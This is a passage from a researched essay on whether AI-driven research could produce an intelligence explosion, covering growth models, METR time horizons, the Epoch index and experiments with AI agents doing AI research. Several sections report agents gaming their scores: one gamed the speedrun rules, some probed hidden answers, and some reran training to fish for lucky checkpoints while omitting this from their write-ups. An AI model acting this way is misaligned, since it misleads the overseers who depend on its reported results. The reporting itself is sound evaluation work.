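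In the earlier example, p = 1.2, with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. If extra labour added nothing, the exponent would drop to 1 − β, or 0.2, and the ten doublings that took 5.8 years would take about 340 years. In practice AI companies keep buying chips, so progress would slow much less than that, but it would again depend on the supply of chips.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, starting in 2014 at the earliest and ending in 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and labour probably substitute for each other, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

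Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so the compute required grows with the models. They estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

Both answers come from the same spending. Over the decade, companies shifted their budgets from staff to compute. The price of a unit of compute was falling, so by that measure they were buying more of something as it got cheaper, as you would expect if compute can substitute for people. But the leading models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that kept getting more expensive, as you would expect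 if they couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. They admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

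It would help more to know whether researchers need large experiments. Forethought argues that they often don't, pointing out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson add that better software lets each experiment use less compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, this doesn't help, because the same improvement also goes into the leading model and raises the size that an experiment has to match. A fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't solve the problem either, because AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

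### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain in efficiency feeding back into research immediately. In reality, developers train a system, the system does some research, and only then can anyone build the next one. The length of this cycle is the generation time. In August 2026, Ord showed that including this delay makes a mathematical singularity much harder to reach.

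If every trip takes at least a day, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite, however large the improvements become. A can head towards infinity on a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. In that case, adding the same amount each time is enough. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985 in which digital researchers kept Moore's law going, so that each doubling of computer speed halved the time they needed for the next.

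Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually exceed every exponential curve but remain finite on every date. In the standard equation, growth reaches infinity in a finite time for any p above 1, but Ord attributes this to the equation's particular form. He gives the example of researchers who each become slightly more productive as their numbers grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the total. Growth would then be doubly exponential, which is extremely fast, but the total would never become infinite.

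This also limits what we can learn from measurements. An r above 1 over several years is some evidence for an explosion, but Ord argues that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out that growth is heading for a singularity. Feedback might start weak and strengthen later, or start strong and weaken.

Ord disagrees with Eth and Davidson about how short a generation can become. Rewriting the software tools around a model may take seconds. Developing a better way to train one takes months, and Ord thinks a new technology for making chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. If software became thirty times more efficient, they suggest, developers could use part of the gain to finish training in a third of the time and the rest to make the system ten times larger. Repeating this often enough would bring training time close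 to zero. Ord thinks it more likely that each kind of loop has a minimum length. Quick changes to the surrounding tools would soon stop producing improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

The singularity thesis doesn't depend on reaching infinity, though. If each generation takes three months, forty of them fit into ten years. If each is 10% more efficient than the last, the total gain is about 45-fold, and if each is twice as efficient, it is about a trillionfold. A minimum generation time, like other bottlenecks, is therefore a much weaker objection to an explosion by the mid-2030s than to one within days.

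### More researchers or better ones

The standard model starts from AI that already does research as well as a person, and A is a measure of efficiency. A rise in A adds more such researchers without making any of them cleverer. Ord says this is really a model of an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion". The result is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that merely runs very fast.

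Ord regards the model as a rough lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. Eth and Davidson include gains in intelligence by counting a new ability as one doubling of software if it raises the total amount of thinking AI can do by as much as doubling its efficiency would. This keeps the equation simple, but it assumes that enough ordinary minds are worth one better mind. Vinge used the example of a sped-up dog to argue that this isn't always true.

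Even unlimited efficiency might leave AI weak at some kinds of work. Ord notes that much of AI's recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. When nobody has a reliable way to grade the work, extra compute may not help much, and AI could still fall short of human ability after an efficiency explosion. Some measures can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite once the machine stops failing at its task, even a modest one.

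### Naam's weaker loop

Ramez Naam, whose example of Intel's processors featured in the philosophical debate, usually writes as an optimist about technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". His estimate is for fully automated research, so his doubts don't depend on people staying involved. Yudkowsky's chain reaction needs each improvement to set off at least one more, but on Naam's estimate each would set off only about 0.1 to 0.2 more. Feedback would then add at most a quarter to the original improvement before dying away.

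Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

Naam's estimate is below Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2, but the two can hardly be measuring the same thing. If r were 0.2 for software efficiency, each doubling would take 32 times as much research as the one before. At 0.1, it would take about a thousand times as much. Epoch estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is about sixteen doublings. No research workforce could have grown fast enough to achieve that many at Naam's rates.

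The two sides differ partly in what they count as progress. Forethought starts from efficiency and adds an allowance for new abilities, while Naam focuses more on what AI can accomplish. He argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive gains in AI metrics bring sharply diminishing returns. His kind of progress is more relevant to the arrival of superintelligence but harder to measure. As with chess ratings, an estimate of the loop's strength may depend on which scale the forecaster picks.

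They also differ over what drove past progress. In its raw estimates, Forethought attributes progress to researchers, and it later corrects for the growth in compute. Naam emphasises that keeping up the pace has taken exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI merely to stop progress from slowing. If past progress came mostly from chips and money, a loop that supplies only labour will be weak. Whitfill and Wu faced the same uncertainty, which a good estimate of σ would largely resolve.

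A third disagreement is about how much adding researchers helps. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. That amounts to a low λ in the growth equation. With β at 0.8, lowering λ from 1 to 0.6 reduces p from 1.2 to 0.8 and lengthens the time needed for a thousandfold gain from under six years to twenty. Eth and Davidson's projections of the first year after automation omit duplicated effort, and their data come from human researchers rather than copies of a single model. Naam's doubts seem well founded, though nobody has measured λ for AI researchers.

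Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September 2026. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated two months later that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. Both sides' models allow for such a speed-up, because the pace rises when AI takes over more of the research, even if the loop is too weak to keep raising it afterwards.

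## What measured trends in AI ability show

Naam and Forethought disagree about the strength of the self-improvement loop partly because they count different things as progress. Other researchers measure what AI can do over time. The two best-known measures are METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both have risen quickly, but progress can be fast without accelerating, and the singularity thesis requires it to keep accelerating.

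### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the questions are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. A program can check whether each result is right. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.

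An AI agent attempts each task six times. It usually does well on short tasks and badly on long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about 50% of the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster. The people METR times are new to each project, like freelancers. Someone who knew the project would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do whatever an employee does in two hours. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but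 on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The measured horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon at only about one hour. Even if the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would take more than a year to reach 12 hours. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised might prefer to know the 99% horizon, which METR doesn't report because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

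### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months and described progress as accelerating.

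| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | early 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year, from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7, and about eightfold in the second, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic used these three models to illustrate the speed-up, but growth slowed between them.

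Part of that early surge may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Anthropic's models crossed that easier range between early 2024 and early 2025, when the trend seemed to steepen. The effect can't explain the growth since then, because the models were already past that range.

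The doubling time changes little under other checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by about five months.

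### METR's November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. But the margin of error for that result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because testers need plenty of tasks that an agent fails in order to measure its horizon, and few remained. In January, METR had more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). In May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

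METR published its answer in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added far longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is close to the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

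The models did worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models have improved at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

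Measurement is getting harder, partly because nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Open-ended work has no answer key, so a person must judge every result. Even when answers are checkable, timing several experts on a week-long task takes weeks of paid work, and METR more often has to estimate the human time for its longest tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

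### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, 37 by Todd's count in spring 2026, so it doesn't depend on any single set of tasks. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then finds the score that best fits each AI model's results. Two AI models can therefore be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and the series continues when models reach the maximum score on an old benchmark. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

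As with chess ratings, a straight line on this scale can represent exponential growth on another. Forecasters who convert index scores into time horizons usually match each extra point to a fixed percentage increase in the horizon, so a steady climb in the index and a horizon that doubles at regular intervals describe the same trend.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. So progress sped up once, but it hasn't clearly sped up again. The best score rose at almost 15 points a year from September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

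The same data are weak evidence of trends over a few months, because each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. The record seemed to accelerate between December 2025 and April 2026, when it rose at a rate of 18 points a year, and then to level off over the next three months, when it rose by less than one point.

Not every developer sped up. None of the models Google released between March and July 2026 beat the score of its Gemini 3.1 Pro from February. Anthropic's best score rose about 11 points a year between February and November 2025, and about 23 a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic started that second period behind Google and ended it in the lead, so some of its gain was catching up. Anthropic's own version of the index shows a sharper rise for its models, perhaps because it includes more coding and agent tasks.

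### How uneven are these abilities?

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. In the same month, Kelly Hong of Epoch tested six models on ordinary work from Epoch's office. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

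AI models can improve quickly at tasks they once failed. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. People could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

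AI agents have improved similarly at paid work, but from a lower starting point. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which means the model still failed on most of the projects.

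The most capable models also don't reliably decline to answer when they don't have the right answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In the autumn of 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Guessing does little harm in mathematics if a proof checker rejects the bad attempts, but it matters much more in a job where nobody checks the answer.

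METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The arrival of superintelligence therefore depends on the abilities that develop slowest, while the best-known charts mostly show those that develop fastest.

### From the trend to superintelligence

The tasks that are easiest to score are also best suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Progress on them may therefore be weak evidence of progress on other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The companies' data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

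The comparison is loose because the 26.7 hours was converted from index scores rather than measured, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. Even a gap this large is only about seven doublings. If AI's performance on real work stayed that far behind the benchmarks, the lag would be a little over two years, which hardly matters in a ten-year forecast. The gap would matter if performance on real work were also improving more slowly, and Naam found that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. This is the most serious challenge to the trend, though four months of data from one company can't settle the question.

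The trend also depends on money and compute, which have been growing exponentially, as Naam has long argued. Todd estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. A decade of eightfold annual growth would multiply revenue a billion times, which is impossible. Unless each advance in AI research takes less money than the last, ability should improve more slowly once spending growth slows.

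The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so a good exponential fit cannot rule out a later plateau. METR chose not to fit an S-curve to its data because it had seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Anthropic considers a plateau unlikely, writing, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." That observation is good evidence about the recent past, but it doesn't show where the curve would bend.

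People who predicted a plateau have a poor record. Todd notes that Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, when many people were saying that training ever larger models had stopped producing much improvement. People who expected sudden leaps have sometimes been wrong too. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. The safest forecast for the next year or two is that the trend will continue.

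A decade is much harder to predict, since METR's record covers less than eight years. If a horizon of 40 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months for ten years, it would reach about 200 million years of full-time work, and nobody could time a person on a task that long. Time horizons measure AI against work that skilled people can complete, so they can show AI catching up with those people on longer jobs, but not how far it has surpassed them.

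### What acceleration would look like

A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would mean very fast exponential growth, and growth faster than exponential would require the doubling time to keep falling. It has fallen since 2019, but the latest drop, from about four months to 3.6, is no larger than the differences ErnestScribbler found between reasonable ways of analysing the data. On Epoch's index, acceleration would mean that the yearly gain keeps rising, from 14 points to perhaps 20 and then 30. The best score across all developers would have to show this pattern, since a single company can speed up by catching up with its rivals.

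A single strong model isn't enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be ahead of the trend on agent tasks, Todd considered four explanations. The result might have been a fluke, or it might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. AI might have been learning general skills that help with tasks of any length. Or AI might have been speeding up Anthropic's research, the only one of the four that would be the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Todd found the first two most plausible.

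Under the third explanation, time horizons could accelerate without any self-improvement. Many forecasters expect that an agent able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks will soon manage several months. If they are right, the horizon will rise sharply at some point even if the underlying research proceeds at its usual pace. A reader of Todd's article replied that being able to handle projects of several weeks doesn't make junior programmers ready to lead projects lasting years.

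Even if the speed-up is real, AI's own research may explain little of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Public trends cannot separate these causes, because compute, methods and AI's share of the research have all grown together. If progress kept accelerating after compute growth levelled off, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves AI.

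## Controlled tests of whether AI can do AI research

Experimenters can give an AI agent a research task and compare its work with a person's, whereas public trends cannot show how much AI contributes to its own progress. The result depends heavily on whether they test execution or research judgement. Execution means writing the code, running the experiments and improving a method once someone has set the goal. Research judgement, often called taste, means deciding which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most tests since then have supported this view.

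### Tests with a fixed score

Anthropic gives the same test to every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. According to Anthropic, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

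The rise from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that models have improved at this kind of work. But the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in training real models. We also don't know how far a person could get in a month.

Gains are much smaller where people have already competed to save every fraction of a second. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested whether several models could beat the human record of 1.98 seconds for training a program to recognise small pictures. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic's Fable cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, but it also gamed the rules, so people had to regrade much of its work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar success, in which an AI system beat the best human version of a program used in protein folding by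 more than 15%. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

In a more ambitious experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may one day face the same difficulty in supervising AI more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered, from 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher to 100% if it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

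The agents built on the human team's work rather than competing with it from the same starting point. They had the team's code, and the graph in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* shows them starting from the human result. The two people had been adapting earlier methods, so their 23% doesn't show what a human team could have invented with more time. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked. Some kept whichever run scored best by luck, and some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed.

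The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, which suggests that the agents had found something real. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on a full-sized Claude model, the score rose by only half a point, within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues suspect they implemented the method badly. People had given each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without that help, the agents settled on a few familiar approaches and improved more slowly.

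In a follow-up experiment, human directions no longer helped. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattering the user, out of small models. They also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

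The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, which is better evidence about judgement. Experienced researchers may have little guidance to add on problems that already have good benchmarks, although people still chose the faults and the benchmarks here.

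### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%.

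Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so the 64% score doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In another 127 moments, when the person's next step was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half the moments were of each kind, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with those two scores about 42% of the time.

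The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Both figures also depend on one Claude model's assessment of another's suggestions.

### Inventing a method

Research groups outside Anthropic have set agents harder tasks, with much worse results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch in which agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training on text. Their techniques were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet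 access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An employer who has to check every result for practices like this saves much less time by using AI.

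Epoch's standard was demanding, because SDPO is a published success and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too. Without a group of people working under the same conditions, we can't tell whether 15% is poor by an ordinary researcher's standards.

Results from newer models cast doubt on the idea that AI executes well and only lacks judgement. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably read the SDPO paper during training, so they didn't need to invent anything. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. However, giving up on a method that works could also count as bad judgement.

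### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents even more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper on each. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike those it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate allowance of graphics chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

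One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. Yet the agents did all the engineering themselves, repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. In a survey before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But when those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

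Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a repeat of the tables task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The researchers could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also help explain why Fable 5 made no progress on Epoch's test.

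In both shadow evaluations, people chose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that choose their own question and then produce a complete paper. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty and generality low.

Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and a few papers have passed. Kirgis and colleagues think this proves little, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI reviewers can't easily replace human ones, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on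 an AI reviewer alone.

### METR's trials with programmers

In 2025, METR ran a trial to find out whether AI made experienced open-source programmers faster. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers nevertheless thought AI had sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). People still cite this trial as evidence that AI slows programmers down, but it tested the tools of early 2025.

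METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

The true speed-up was probably larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk doing it without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work that AI helps with most. Many programmers also run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer measures how much they get done. METR now considers the design unreliable. The 2025 trial is still a good reason to be wary of people's own estimates of how much AI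 helps them, including in staff surveys at AI companies.

### Why a fixed score helps so much

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can quickly score each attempt. A bad idea then wastes little time. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip, so the agents could try well over a hundred methods for most faults. Without a score, an agent must decide for itself whether to trust an experiment, and the agents in the shadow evaluations often judged this badly. People still make most of these decisions. On 30 November 2026, the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute reported that people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

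Wen and colleagues doubt that taste is always necessary. If only the final result matters, agents can explore many directions and keep whatever works. This is a good strategy when experiments take little time and compute. It would be much harder with the largest models, because trying a hundred ideas at that scale could use more compute than any company has. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with faults that appear only when an agent has been working for days, since every test would take a long time. Judgement therefore matters most in the experiments that take the most time or compute to repeat, and if automated researchers outgrow the supply of compute, more of their experiments will be hard to repeat.

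### A lasting limit or a late skill?

Anthropic takes both readings of this evidence seriously. One is that research taste, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, may be a lasting limit. Adding compute and data might never produce it, in which case AI would need a new design. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs something to reward, and nobody has a quick way to score a research question.

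Taste may also be one more skill that models acquire late. Anthropic points out that models once failed at explaining jokes and later became good at it. The improvement on the 129 decisions supports this reading, as does the finding that agents in the shadow evaluations did better work when they reasoned for longer.

If AI can learn to grade research, developers could use the grades as rewards to train judgement directly. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and its criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether it would accept a good one. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

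AI could greatly speed up research even if it never develops research taste. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and AI couldn't speed it up at all, research could become at most twenty times faster, by the same arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck example. That would transform the field, but as research neared this limit, better AI would add little speed and the loop would stop accelerating.

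### Telling the two readings apart

The best test would be to repeat the shadow evaluation with each new generation of models, using new unpublished papers each time because newer models may have read the old ones, as happened with SDPO. The graders should also receive papers by people who had the same question, time and money, without knowing which papers came from AI. Including some good papers would show whether AI reviewers can recognise them. Letting the agents choose some of the questions would test their judgement on a task that people did for them in the original experiment.

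If taste is a skill that models develop late, the agents' grades should rise towards the human ones as models improve. If the grades stay low for several generations while scores on fixed goals keep climbing, taste is much more likely to be a lasting limit. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, and Epoch plans to expand its own test. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses a cheaper method, scoring agents on how closely their decisions match those of human researchers. But an agent that found a better approach than the human one would lose marks.

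Good grades would show that AI can do open-ended research, but an intelligence explosion requires more. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. To test for that, researchers would have to let one model help build the next, then measure whether the new model was better at that job. Chen and colleagues have tried the first step, having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. They did not test whether the improved Opus was better at improving other models.

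## What is observed inside AI companies

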